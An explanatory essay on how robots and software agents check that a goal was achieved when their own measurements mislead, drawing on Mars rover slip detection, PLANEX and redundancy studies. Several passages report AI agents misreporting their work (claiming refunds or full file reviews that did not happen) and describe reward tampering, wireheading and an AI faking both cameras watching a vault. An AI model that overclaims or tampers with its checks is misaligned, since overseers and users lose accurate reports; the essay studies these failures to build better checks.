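# How autonomous systems can check that a goal has been achieved when their own measurements may mislead

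## Why a system's own measurements can report a success that did not happen

An autonomous system is a robot or a piece of software that carries out a task without a person directing each step. It can judge whether it has finished only from what it measures, such as how far a motor has turned, what a camera shows, or whether a program passed its tests. These measurements usually reflect whether the task is done. When they indicate success but the task is not done, the system stops and reports success anyway, and no one may notice the mistake until something that depended on the task goes wrong.

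### Ten metres on ice

Suppose someone tells a wheeled robot to drive ten metres. Its wheels are 0.5 m in circumference, so the robot counts twenty turns, stops, and reports that it has driven ten metres. The report is roughly right on dry concrete, but if the wheels spin in place on ice, the robot reports ten metres without having moved.

The counter works, but the conversion from turns to metres failed because it is valid only while the wheels grip. The *goal* is the state of the world that the user wants, here a robot ten metres further on. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity used in place of the goal, here the count of wheel turns. A *check* is any procedure that decides whether the robot reached the goal, and this robot's check compares the count with twenty. *Ground truth* is what actually happened, or the best record of it, such as a tape measurement taken along the ice afterwards.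 A *false success* is a report that the robot reached the goal when it did not.

Estimating distance from wheel turns is called *wheel odometry*, and the shortfall on ice is called *slip*. *Improved Planetary Rover Inertial Navigation and Wheel Odometry Performance* (2019) defines slip as $i = 1 - v/(r\omega)$, where $v$ is the vehicle's forward speed, $r$ is the wheel's radius and $\omega$ is the rate at which the wheel turns. On the ice $v$ is zero, so slip is 1 however fast the wheels turn. A wheel counter measures $\omega$ but not $v$, which the paper's rover estimated by inertial navigation, using accelerometers and gyroscopes.

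The state of the world can differ from what a robot has observed of it. Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, describe a *belief state* as the set of world states that are possible as far as the system knows, or a probability distribution over them. A robot with a belief state could keep both the possibility that it has moved ten metres and the possibility that it is still at the start, until an observation ruled one out. Many working systems keep a single assumed state instead. ROSPlan, an influential program that connects planning software to robot skills, has a standard interface that writes an action's expected effects into the robot's record of the world. A programmer who wants to allow for an action that sometimes fails must write that interface from scratch. Separate sensing can still correct the record, but until it does, the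 record can show a false success even without a bad measurement. If the model predicts that an action will open a door, the record shows the door as open whether or not it opened. Another system that Wertheim and Brafman describe, the CLIPS Executive, lets the programmer mark a fact as one to be sensed, and a sensing action then follows every skill that changes that fact.

*Tightly-coupled Monocular Visual-odometric SLAM using Wheels and a MEMS Gyroscope* (2018) describes a test much like the ice example. Experimenters let a small robot drive normally, held it still while its wheels kept spinning, then released it, using an upward-facing camera to detect the slip. They also moved the robot by hand to a new place, so that it had travelled further than its wheel measurements indicated.

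Ordinary driving produces smaller errors of the same sort. In *Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers in Differential-Drive Mobile Robots*, Mandve and Kant (2026) ran a two-wheeled robot through 539 usable trials of emergency braking and turning on a tiled floor. The robot ended each turn when its wheel count reached a fixed value, nominally 90 degrees, and an overhead camera not used for steering recorded its actual heading. In the two manoeuvres that drive the wheels in opposite directions, the average gap between the heading calculated from the wheels and the heading recorded by the camera grew by about 5 degrees as the approach speed rose from 45 to 65 cm/s. In the two gentler turns, it changed by less than 0.4 degrees. Slip may not explain the whole gap, because a small error in the assumed distance between the wheels would add to it. The wheel signals alone cannot show how much of the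 gap is slip, and by its wheel count the robot had completed the turn.

### False success in software

Software agents also report false successes, and these can often be checked against an exact record of what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents on a benchmark where a program compares the final database with what it should contain. In one illustration, an agent tells a customer that $686 has been refunded to their card, but the database contains no such refund. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could inspect the outcome independently. The independent inspection may explain the difference, but Advani could not show this because only one domain allowed it.

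Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In a case from the same collection of sessions, an agent repaired a database start-up routine and announced that the missing tables would now exist. The tables were still missing because the new routine discarded every block of database commands that began with a comment, and all of them did. The user found this out by restarting the server.

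*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents instructed to review a set of files had read them. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. This failure differs slightly from that of the robot on ice, which had no evidence that it was standing still and needed better measurements. The agent's own log already showed which files it had skipped, so it only needed to check the log.

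### Monitoring and reward

In robotics, watching for such failures is called *execution monitoring*, which *Programming Robot Behaviors with Execution Management Functions* (2021) describes as the process by which a robot observes and judges its own behaviour, including whether it has reached its goal or run out of time. Wertheim and Brafman distinguish monitoring from sensing. Sensing updates the record of the world, while monitoring also carries an intention to respond, for instance by halting or planning again. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by whether they act before, during or after an action. A check beforehand can reject a bad route and a check during the action can stop it, but judging the outcome takes the full record, which exists only afterwards. The system that counts twenty turns uses that count both to decide when to stop and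 to judge whether it has succeeded.

Other systems learn what to do from a score. In *reinforcement learning*, a *reward function* assigns a number to each state or observation. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. *Training* adjusts the policy over many attempts, towards actions that bring more reward. If the reward is one point for twenty turns of the wheel, a policy that spins the wheel on ice gets the same reward as one that drives, so training does not favour driving.

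### Three ways a proxy misleads

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes all such failures with one formula, $\hat r = C_s(\dot r)$. Here $\hat r$ is the reward that the system observes, $\dot r$ is the true reward, and $C_s$ is a function, different in each state $s$ of the world, that may distort the true reward. Where $C_s$ does not change the reward, the observed reward is a sound proxy. The formula is deliberately general and covers cases that need quite different repairs, so it helps to separate them.

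A proxy can be *faulty*, meaning that it is wrong about the quantity it is supposed to measure. Causes include slip, a broken sensor, and drift, which is the slow build-up of small errors. *Contact-Anchored Proprioceptive Odometry for Legged and Wheel-Legged Robots* (2026) names wheel slip as a likely source of drift over long distances. Some faults are random and shrink when the system averages repeated readings, but slip on ice produces the same error on every drive, so averaging does not remove it. Everitt and colleagues similarly distinguish noise, which most reinforcement-learning methods tolerate, from corruption, which can push the observed reward consistently above or below its true value.

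A proxy can also be *incomplete*, meaning that the number is accurate but doesn't cover everything the goal includes. The robot might drive ten metres, accurate to the millimetre, but knock over a child on the way. Everitt and colleagues cite a real case from a boat-racing game, in which a trained agent got a high score by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but lost every race. The game counted the hits correctly, so the designers would have had to specify what they wanted more fully rather than make the counter more precise.

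Finally, the system's own actions can influence the proxy. *Tampering* means changing what a measurement reports without bringing about what it was meant to measure. The ten-metre robot could tamper by propping its wheels off the ground. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models an agent that alters its reward sensor so that it always reports 1, whatever the true value. A system can tamper without intending to deceive anyone. Training that favours high readings will favour any way of getting them that the system comes across, including tampering.

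The line between a fault and tampering is not always clear. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. If the robot wanders in once, the false reading is a fault, but if training then favours policies that stand in the shower all day, the fault has become tampering, even though nobody has touched the wiring.

### What makes a second check worth having

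The obvious remedy is to check twice. How much a second check adds depends on when it fails. An *independent check* is one that is no more likely to be wrong when the proxy is wrong than when the proxy is right. Suppose that 10% of the robot's drives slip unnoticed. The share of all drives that end in an undetected false success is then

$$P(\text{proxy wrong}) \times P(\text{check wrong} \mid \text{proxy wrong}).$$

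If the second check misses 5% of the slipped drives, 0.5% of all drives are wrongly reported as successes. If it is fooled by the same thing as the first check and misses 90% of them, the figure is 9%, hardly better than the 10% with no second check. A counter on the opposite wheel would behave like this, because both wheels are on the ice.

Overall accuracy can hide the difference entirely. The checks below all face the same robot with the same 10% of slipped drives.

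| Second check | Wrong when the robot slipped | Wrong when it did not | Wrong overall | Undetected false successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Partly shares the cause | 50% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Mostly shares the cause | 90% | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Independent but crude | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2% |

The top two checks are both right on 95% of drives, but one lets through ten times as many false successes as the other. The crude check is wrong four times as often as the partly shared one but catches more slips. In exchange, it raises false alarms on 18% of all drives, which may or may not be acceptable.

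Checks that are assumed to be independent can also fail together. Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by running several separately written versions of a program and taking the majority answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They used 27 programs written from one specification by students at two universities, who were told not to discuss it, and ran each program on a million random cases. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. Based on their figures, about 126 such cases would be expected if the failures were independent. Some of the programmers, working separately, had overlooked the same one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The *shared cause of error* seems to have been in the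 geometry, so using separate authors did not remove it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and got 429 joint failures, against an expected 115. Voting still helped, reducing failures from 387 in a million for the average program to 131 in a million for the average majority of three. Their figures imply that the average trio would have failed less than once in a million if the failures had been independent.

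Physical equipment has the same weakness, and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, collects separate data on failures in which a single shared cause disables two or more components. With tampering, the shared cause can be the system itself. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses the example of a diamond in a vault watched by two cameras. If an AI fakes the footage from one camera, the two contradict each other. If it fakes both well enough, they agree and no trace of the tampering remains. Cameras that fail independently when the cause is dust or a power cut may still fail together when an adversary can reach both.

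None of this lets a system observe the world without signals. Mandve and Kant's overhead camera had a position bias of about 0.3 cm when they tested it against surveyed marks. Knight and Leveson checked their 27 programs against a twenty-eighth, and acknowledged that they would have missed a fault common to all 28. In practice, ground truth is a signal that people have better reason to trust. It is therefore useful to ask whether any further evidence fails in different circumstances from the proxy.

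Which measurements mislead a system can depend on the conditions and on the quantity being estimated. *Monocular visual-inertial SLAM algorithm combined with wheel speed anomaly detection* (2020) reports a test in which violent back-and-forth driving was used to make a robot's wheels slide. The sliding barely affected the heading estimated from wheel speed and inertial readings, but the position error grew because distance still came from the wheels. An estimate from a camera and inertial sensors was unaffected because it did not use wheel speed. In a dark corridor with good grip, the camera would be less reliable than the wheels.

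### Five approaches

Roboticists compare measurements that fail in different ways. When a rover's wheels spin without moving it, as happened on Mars, the sensors disagree. Designers of tests and rewards try to define an explicit test of success before the system starts. Machine-learning researchers train a *success detector*, a model that judges from images or records whether the system completed the task. Theorists of agent design propose that the system pursue a state of the world, as represented in its internal *world model*, rather than a high reading on a signal. Researchers who study proxy objectives reply that every check is itself a proxy, and that pressure to pass it tends to make it a worse measure of the goal, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. These groups disagree about how many measurements it takes to recover the truth, and about whether a check can stay reliable when the system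 gains by passing it.

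## The robotics view: compare measurements that fail in different ways

A mistaken record of the world usually has more than one observable consequence. If a robot records a ten-metre drive but has not moved, its camera will still show the same rocks, and it will fail to find the object it came for. Roboticists use these consequences as checks. If a fault corrupts one measurement but not another, the two will disagree, and the robot can detect the problem without a person watching.

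### A success test inside the robot's own model

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes an early version of this idea in PLANEX, a program that carried out plans for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The robot was a battery-powered vehicle with a push bar and a television camera. A separate program, STRIPS, made the plans. It used a world model made of logical statements, such as "door 1 is open", and a description of each action. The description listed the action's preconditions (the statements that must be true beforehand) and the statements that the action should add to the model or delete from it.

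A plan can go wrong as soon as something unexpected happens. For each point in the plan, PLANEX therefore worked out a minimal set of statements that had to be true for the remaining steps to succeed. Fikes called this set a *kernel model*. In a plan of $n$ actions, the final kernel $K_{n+1}$ contains the statements that STRIPS used to prove that the task would be complete. PLANEX built the earlier kernels by working backwards:

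$$K_i = \text{Pre}_i \cup (K_{i+1} \setminus \text{Add}_i)$$

Here $\text{Pre}_i$ is the set of statements that STRIPS used to prove the preconditions of action $i$, and $\text{Add}_i$ is the set of statements it adds. So before action $i$, the robot needs whatever that action requires, plus whatever later steps require that the action will not supply.

Before every action, PLANEX searched the kernels from the last to the first. If it could prove everything in the final kernel from the current model, the task was complete and it stopped. If it could prove some earlier kernel $K_i$, it ran action $i$. If it could prove none of them, it called STRIPS for a new plan. The backward order let the program skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed.

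Fikes illustrated this by describing how he expected a run to go. The robot had to get box 1 next to box 2 and box 2 next to box 3. Its model contained three mistakes. It placed box 1 some way from box 2, although the two were already side by side. It also left out box 5 and listed a closed door as open. The plan had six steps: go to box 1, push it to box 2, go into the next room, go to box 3, push it back through the door, and push it to box 2.

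PLANEX cannot prove from this model that boxes 1 and 2 are together, or that the robot is next to box 1, so it starts with the first step. On the way, the robot bumps into box 5. It backs off, takes a picture and adds the box to the model. PLANEX then repeats the step by a route that avoids the obstacle. The robot reaches the place where the model puts box 1 but does not make the expected contact, so it takes another picture and corrects the box's position. PLANEX can now prove that boxes 1 and 2 are together, so it skips the push and sends the robot to the door. The door turns out to be closed, and no kernel holds any longer. STRIPS plans a way round through two other doors, and the robot fetches box 3. After the last push, PLANEX can prove the final kernel and reports success.

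In this example, the robot checked its environment by touch and vision. PLANEX's success test is a proof inside the model. Fikes guarantees that the remaining steps will complete the task if the statements in a kernel are true *in the robot's environment* and the actions work as described. The proof cannot establish the first condition because it shows only that the statements follow from the model, so the test is no more reliable than the sensing that keeps the model up to date.

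The backward search also makes some errors harder to detect than others. If the model wrongly places box 1 away from box 2, the robot drives to the wrong spot and discovers the mistake. But if the model wrongly places all three boxes together, PLANEX proves the final kernel at once and stops, so the robot never goes anywhere that could expose the error. A robot that relies on surprises to correct its model therefore needs to take a measurement after it appears to have finished.

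### Fifty metres of wheel turns and two metres of tracks

NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers landed on Mars in January 2004. Their drivers on Earth typically sent one set of commands per Martian day, so each rover had to track its own position during a drive. It measured heading with gyroscopes and distance with wheel odometry. The design goal was an error of no more than 10% over 100 m, which the rovers met easily on good ground but not on steep slopes or sand.

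On sol 446, in late April 2005, Opportunity set out to drive 90 m. *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights*, a caption from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, reports that the rover was driving backwards and had covered nearly 40 m when its wheels began to slip in a ripple of sand about a third of a metre high and 2.5 m wide. The wheels kept turning enough to have covered the rest of the planned distance. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies report in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that the wheels turned enough to travel 50 m on open ground, but the churned-up tracks were only 2 m long. If the tracks represent all the rover's progress in the ripple, slip averaged $1 - 2/50$, or 96%.

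Opportunity halted because it detected that it had not properly made the turn at the end of its plan, not because of the missing 48 m. Its heading came from gyroscopes, so the turn was probably the first chance to check the wheel measurements against one that did not depend on grip. If the plan had ended on a straight stretch, the onboard record would have shown a completed drive, and the error would have gone unnoticed until people on Earth looked at the pictures.

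Engineers spent more than a week testing ways out under simulated Martian conditions, and the rover took 39 sols to leave the dune. JPL's *Slow Progress in Dune (Left Rear Wheel)* (2005) reports that in eight of the escape drives the rover advanced 26 cm while its wheels turned enough to cover 46 m, a slip of 99.4%.

Opportunity already had software that could have revealed the problem much sooner by estimating the rover's motion from camera images. The drivers had relied on it inside a crater the year before, but they rarely used it in the four months of long drives before sol 446. Each step took nearly three minutes of computing on a 20 MHz processor, which limited the rover to about 10 m an hour. At that speed, the 90 m drive would have taken nine hours.

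### How a camera measures distance

*Visual odometry* estimates a vehicle's motion from how features of the scene shift between images. Opportunity's mast carried two navigation cameras side by side, and both took a picture before each step. The software selected small, corner-like features that were spread across the image and that it could find again later. Because the cameras viewed each feature from slightly different places, the software could calculate its position in three dimensions by extending a ray from each camera and finding where the rays met. Measurement errors usually kept the rays from meeting exactly, and the software discarded the feature if the gap was large.

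The rover then moved, normally by no more than 75 cm so that the images would overlap by at least 60%, and took a second pair of pictures. The software used wheel odometry to predict where each feature should now appear, searched around that point, and calculated the feature's new position. Rocks do not move relative to one another when a rover drives past, so the software discarded features whose distances from the others had changed. It also picked a handful of features at random, calculated the rover's motion from them, and counted how many others fitted that motion to within about half a pixel. It repeated this with other random handfuls, then kept the features that fitted the motion with the highest count.

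The last stage was a fitting problem. Let $P_j$ be the position of feature $j$ relative to the rover before the step, and $P'_j$ its position afterwards. For a rotation $R$ and a shift $T$, the mismatch is

$$e_j = P'_j - R P_j - T.$$

The software chose $R$ and $T$ to minimise $\sum_j e_j^{\top} W_j e_j$. The weight $W_j$ is the inverse of the expected error in feature $j$, so a feature with a blurred match counted less than one with a sharp match. The resulting $R$ and $T$ describe how the ground moved relative to the rover, and reversing them gives the rover's motion over the ground. Opportunity tracked an average of 87 features per step.

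No term in $e_j$ depends on whether the wheels gripped. Maimone and colleagues report a test on Earth in which an engineering model of the rover climbed over rocks on a 2.45 m course, with slip of up to 85%. A surveying instrument recorded its true position. The wheel-based estimate exceeded the 10% limit after 1.4 m. The visual estimate was still within 1% at the end, even though the experimenters had held the vehicle in place during the final step while its wheels turned.

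### The slip check

Visual odometry was too slow to run all the time, so the drivers used it for spot checks. The idea came from Spirit, which took a week to free after a potato-sized rock jammed one of its rear wheels on sol 339. After Opportunity escaped the ripple, its drivers adopted the same method for sand. The rover drove at most 5 m without visual odometry. It then drove another 20 cm with visual odometry running, and stopped for the day if it had made less than a set fraction of the expected progress.

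The calculation is the definition of slip with distances in place of speeds. If the drivers command a 40 cm arc and the cameras measure 20 cm of progress,

$$i = 1 - \frac{20}{40} = 0.5,$$

so half of the commanded motion has been lost. Slip can also exceed 100%. Spirit measured 125% when it tried to climb a slope of more than 25 degrees on sol 206, which means that it slid back 25 cm for every metre that its wheels drove uphill.

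The check proved useful within months. On sol 603, Opportunity's drivers planned a 45 m drive, with the first 35 m blind and a slip check every 5 m. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005), a news article from that October, reports that the rover stopped after the first 5 m because it measured 44.5% slip, above the 40% limit. At that rate, a 20 cm step moves the rover about 11 cm. The front wheels had sunk 4 to 5 cm. Two sols later the rover backed out onto firm rock, with slip of no more than 12%.

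Slip checks saved a lot of time. Eighteen would cover a 90 m drive and take about an hour of computing in total. But a slip check does not measure how far the rover has gone. The rover could slip badly for 3 m, regain its grip and pass the check with a position error of metres. The check limits how long the rover can keep digging itself in, which was the drivers' concern, but other measurements are needed to confirm that it has arrived.

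### How independent the camera is

Visual odometry mostly keeps working when the wheels slip, but it still depends partly on wheel odometry, which predicts where to start searching for each feature. When the wheels have spun in place, the search starts in the wrong part of the image. This seems to have done little harm. The engineers had designed the search to tolerate large shifts, and in the ripple visual odometry measured slips of 98.9% to 99.5%.

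The link between the two measurements is more serious when visual odometry fails. If the software finds too few features or cannot converge on a solution, the rover keeps its initial estimate, which normally comes from the wheels and gyroscopes. The rover could then wrongly conclude from its wheel data that it had reached its goal, because visual odometry had not checked the estimate. The drivers had to write commands that checked whether each update had succeeded. They could also limit the number of failures allowed before the rover stopped.

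Updates failed to converge in 19 of 609 steps on Spirit and 47 of 875 on Opportunity. These rates are weak evidence of how often the cameras fail *when the wheels slip*, especially since the drivers took care to point the cameras at ground with visible texture. Both measurements can fail on loose sand. At Opportunity's site, the smoothest, most featureless ground tended to be flat, where wheel odometry worked well, and the slopes usually had exposed rock for the cameras to track. But the ripple combined poor grip with poor texture, so the engineers aimed the cameras at the rover's own tracks, the only good features in view. On sol 484 the software failed to converge three times and the drive stopped. These failures were a good sign, because they happened when the rover had moved too far for the software to match the tracks.

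Some wrong motion estimates passed every internal test. On sols 137 and 141, a poor setting let the software choose features bunched together on one small, flat area, and it calculated motions that made no sense. On sol 235, the drivers had pointed the cameras at two small rocks, but the software found more features on the rover's own shadow. The rover had moved forward and its shadow had moved with it, so the shadow's features suggested little or no motion and the estimate was wrong. Those features also kept their distances from one another, but their agreement added no evidence because they all moved with the same shadow.

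In a slip check, this kind of error would be a false alarm, since it makes a moving rover appear to stand still. But it also shows that tests can miss problems, because the engineers had never seen visual odometry settle on a wrong answer before the mission. The wide-angle hazard cameras had also worked well for visual odometry in an indoor test area, and the engineers later realised that this was largely because the software had been tracking the walls.

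Maimone and colleagues acknowledge that they had very limited means of measuring what actually happened on Mars. During the escape from the ripple, they compared the onboard estimates with those from a sharper pair of cameras and found an average difference of less than 2 mm per update. This suggests that the onboard images had enough resolution, but it is weaker evidence that the method was accurate, because the same kind of calculation produced both sets of estimates. People also confirmed the slow progress by inspecting the images by eye, without relying on the software.

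### The general form: a residual test

The missed contact in Fikes's example and the slip check on Mars have the same structure. The system predicts what a measurement should be if its record of the world is right, makes the measurement, and examines the difference. Engineers call this difference a *residual*. Its size means little until it is compared with the error that the measurements normally contain. For a distance $d_w$ predicted from the wheels and a distance $d_v$ measured by the cameras, with typical errors $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_v$ that are independent of each other, the test is whether

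$$\frac{|d_w - d_v|}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_v^2}} > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the designer chooses.

Suppose that on firm ground the wheels are typically wrong by 1 cm over a 20 cm step and the cameras by 0.5 cm. These errors are invented for illustration. With the slip from sol 603, the residual would be 8.9 cm, about eight times its expected size. If $\tau$ is 3 and the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone would raise an alarm about once in 370 steps. A lower threshold would catch smaller slips but stop the rover unnecessarily more often.

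JPL engineers built a test of this kind for a research rover. *Path Following With Slip Compensation for a Mars Rover* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2005) describes software that combined visual odometry with inertial measurements and compared the result with a wheel-based estimate that assumed no slip. If the difference was not statistically significant, the software used the wheel data to improve its estimate. Otherwise, it treated the difference as slip and adjusted the steering and wheel speeds to bring the rover back to its path. Opportunity's 40% limit was a cruder test with a different purpose. Its drivers wanted to know whether the rover was about to get stuck, and a statistical test can detect slip too small to matter.

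Small errors can also stay below the threshold. In the same invented example, a steady loss of 1 cm in every 20 cm step gives a residual of only 0.9 times its expected size, so no single step would raise an alarm. After a hundred steps the gap is a metre, but the expected error has grown only to about 11 cm because random errors partly cancel, so the ratio is about 9. Testing over long stretches as well as single steps therefore catches slow slip, though it cannot distinguish slip from a slightly wrong value for the wheel size.

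A large residual shows that something is wrong, but not which measurement is at fault. The JPL software was designed to attribute the error to the wheels, which is sensible on sand. But a shadow like the one on sol 235 might have made it steer to correct a slip that had not happened. A third measurement can help identify which of the first two is wrong, and there are theorems about how many sensors are enough.

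Small residuals are harder to interpret. If the errors of the two measurements have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is

$$\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_v^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_w\sigma_v.$$

As $\rho$ rises, the two measurements agree more closely, but neither becomes more accurate. With equal errors and a correlation of 1, they always agree exactly. Agreement is therefore informative only to the extent that there are good reasons to think the measurements fail separately. Those reasons have to come from knowledge of how the sensors work, not from the readings.

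### Sutton's verification principle

The methods so far are engineering solutions to particular failures. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argues more generally that a system should check its own knowledge against experience. His verification principle, proposed in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), holds that an AI system can acquire knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge without help from people.

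Sutton's main argument is that a system that cannot tell whether it is right can grow no larger than people can monitor, because people have to find and correct its errors. He points to early chess programs that contained hand-written advice about which moves to make. As programmers added rules, the rules interacted in unexpected ways, and the programs lost out to others that searched ahead and judged moves by their consequences. Sutton notes that even these programs verified only part of what they used. Deep Blue searched ahead to test its moves but relied on a position-scoring function that people had tuned. He adds that planners almost always assume that someone has correctly described by hand what each action does. That criticism applies to STRIPS. PLANEX could detect that a push had failed and repeat it, but the written description of what a push does stayed the same however often it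 failed.

In a note from the previous day, Sutton (2001) points out that "there is a book on the table" is easy to write, but even a small part of its verification, such as the sights and touches involved in picking up the book, is complicated to express. He also separates carrying out a task from checking it. A robot may have a detailed procedure for reaching the lunchroom, with routines for finding the stairs and opening doors, but no test of whether it has arrived. Or it may label something a doorway, fail to get through, and keep making the same mistake because nothing connects the failure to the label. For chairs, he suggests that the robot try sitting on them. If it can measure its success at sitting, it can correct its own visual chair detector.

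The 2001 notes discuss sensations and tests, and later work states the role of prediction more directly. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) describes a line of research, rooted in Sutton's, in which a system represents facts about the world as predictions about what will follow from its own behaviour. For instance, an obstacle to the left becomes a prediction that the robot can test by turning left. On this account, the statement about the book amounts to many conditional predictions, such as that the robot will receive a certain image if it looks there and will feel resistance if it closes its gripper there. In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton says that ground truth comes from predicting what will happen and then seeing what does.

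The robotics view has a philosophical basis in Sutton's *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, which holds that experience is an agent's only access to the world. If so, a robot can only compare some of its experience with other experience, not with the world itself, and the best check available is a prediction that would fail if the robot's record were false.

The argument is limited, however, because different states of the world can satisfy the same predictions. A hollow box with a printed cover looks like a book and resists a gripper like a book, and only a robot that tries to open it will find the difference. Sutton's principle also sets a requirement for having knowledge without specifying which verifications are good enough. A second wheel counter would be verification of a sort, though it fails on the same ice as the first. The chair example works largely because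 sitting involves different sensors and different physical causes from looking, but the principle does not state that verification needs this independence.

Opportunity only partly met Sutton's standard. It measured its own slip, but people chose the 40% limit, decided where to point the cameras and planned around the shadow. Maimone and colleagues acknowledge that a truly autonomous version would have to find suitably textured ground without human help.

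### Checking position against a map from orbit

Perseverance, which landed in 2021, can run visual odometry while driving at close to its top speed, so its drivers don't have to choose between driving fast and measuring slip, as Opportunity's did. But visual odometry measures each step from the one before, so small errors accumulate. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), the rover's estimated position can be off by up to 35 m after a long drive. Comparing wheel and camera measurements cannot remove this error, because neither measures distance from a fixed point.

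The rover's software allows for the growing uncertainty by keeping the rover further from known hazards. Eventually this rules out gaps the rover could safely pass through. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* describes a drive on sol 385 in which the software ruled out a narrow corridor for this reason. In such cases the rover stops and waits while specialists on Earth match its pictures to images from orbit, which can take a day or more.

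In February 2026, Perseverance began doing this matching itself. Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*. After a drive, the rover finds its orientation from the sun and takes a panorama, typically of five stereo pairs. The software converts these into an overhead picture and a height map of the surrounding ground, then slides both across an orbital map to find where they fit best. Because the orientation is already known, the software has to search only north–south and east–west, normally within 30 m of the estimated position.

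The error in this match does not grow with the distance driven, so the match complements visual odometry well. On 2 February, after a 159 m autonomous drive, the match moved the rover's recorded position by 1.27 m and reduced the radius of uncertainty from 8.4 m to 1.5 m. The correction was well within the earlier 8.4 m radius, so the comparison improved the estimate but did not reveal a fault. A second match on 16 February moved the position by 35 cm.

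The evidence for accuracy comes mostly from earlier data. Across 264 panoramas, the method was typically within 0.36 m of the position that human specialists had found, and within 0.93 m in 99% of cases. This is strong evidence that the software can replace the specialists. It is less useful for detecting errors that both would share, such as those from a distortion in the orbital images, because both match the rover's pictures to images from orbit. *Global Localization of the Perseverance Rover via Orbiter-UAV-Rover Collaborative Matching* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds pictures from the rover's companion helicopter and reports an average accuracy of 0.4 m, but its method also uses orbital images as a reference.

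The search also depends on the estimate it is meant to correct. If visual odometry had drifted by 35 m, the true position could lie outside a 30 m search area. Nash and colleagues found that widening the search to as much as 100 m did not significantly affect accuracy, so this weakness seems fixable. The rover also applies several checks before it accepts a new position, including a limit on how far the position may move and minimum scores for match quality.

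The rover also guards against computer faults by running the matching calculation twice and comparing the answers. It needs this check because the calculation runs on a fast commercial processor, originally used to communicate with the helicopter, that has no protection against radiation. In a test in January 2025 the answers differed by 1 mm, and the rover rejected them because it required an exact match. Engineers traced such differences to a few damaged bits of memory, 27 at one count. They blocked off the bad bits, but new ones kept appearing, so they changed the rule to accept answers that agree to within 10 cm. On 2 February the first attempt failed because of a corrupted image, and the next two gave identical answers.

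Running the same program twice protects well against a memory error that affects one run, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in the map or the algorithm. A permanently damaged bit could also, in principle, corrupt both runs in the same way. The rover needs both the repeated runs and the orbital match because they guard against different failures.

Robots on the Moon face a similar problem where many places look alike. *LunarLoc* (2025) reports that its method recovered position in such terrain without drift, to within a centimetre across repeated sessions. This is far more precise than matching to a 25 cm orbital map allows, but the result comes from experiments on Earth, and no lunar mission has yet used the method.

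An autonomous system can measure its position precisely and still have been sent to the wrong place. On sol 304, Opportunity's drivers wanted a patch of rock within reach of the rover's instrument arm. Using visual odometry, the rover crossed more than 8 m of outcrop on a slope of 20 to 24 degrees, and a picture from its front cameras showed the target inside the arm's working area. That picture tested the goal more directly than the position estimate did. If the drivers had calculated the wrong coordinates, the rover could have reached them exactly and satisfied any goal checker that compared its position with the plan, while the rock stayed out of reach.

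## The designer's view: write a test for success

Opportunity's drivers had set the task for sol 304, so they knew that success meant reaching the rock rather than a set of coordinates. Designers of tests and rewards use the same advantage by writing down beforehand what will count as done, as a test that a person or a program can apply to the result.

### Why fix the test in advance

Suppose the designer of the robot that must drive ten metres writes that a drive succeeds if a tape measure laid along the ground afterwards reads between 9.9 and 10.1 m. Other people can criticise this test, for instance because it ignores anything the robot knocks over on the way. They can also repeat the measurement and should get the same answer. And because the designer set the limits before the drive, nobody can quietly widen them later to count an eight-metre drive as a success.

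A system that judges its own work has none of these safeguards. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) treats a software agent's own verdict that it has finished as a proxy, which the agent can improve without improving anything in the world. A small example is the agent that announced that its missing database tables would now exist. A test that started the server and checked for the tables would have caught the error before the user did.

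Written tests also make systems easier to train. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku takes many attempts, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Other tasks lack this asymmetry. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Designers can often make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of test cases does much the same for a program.

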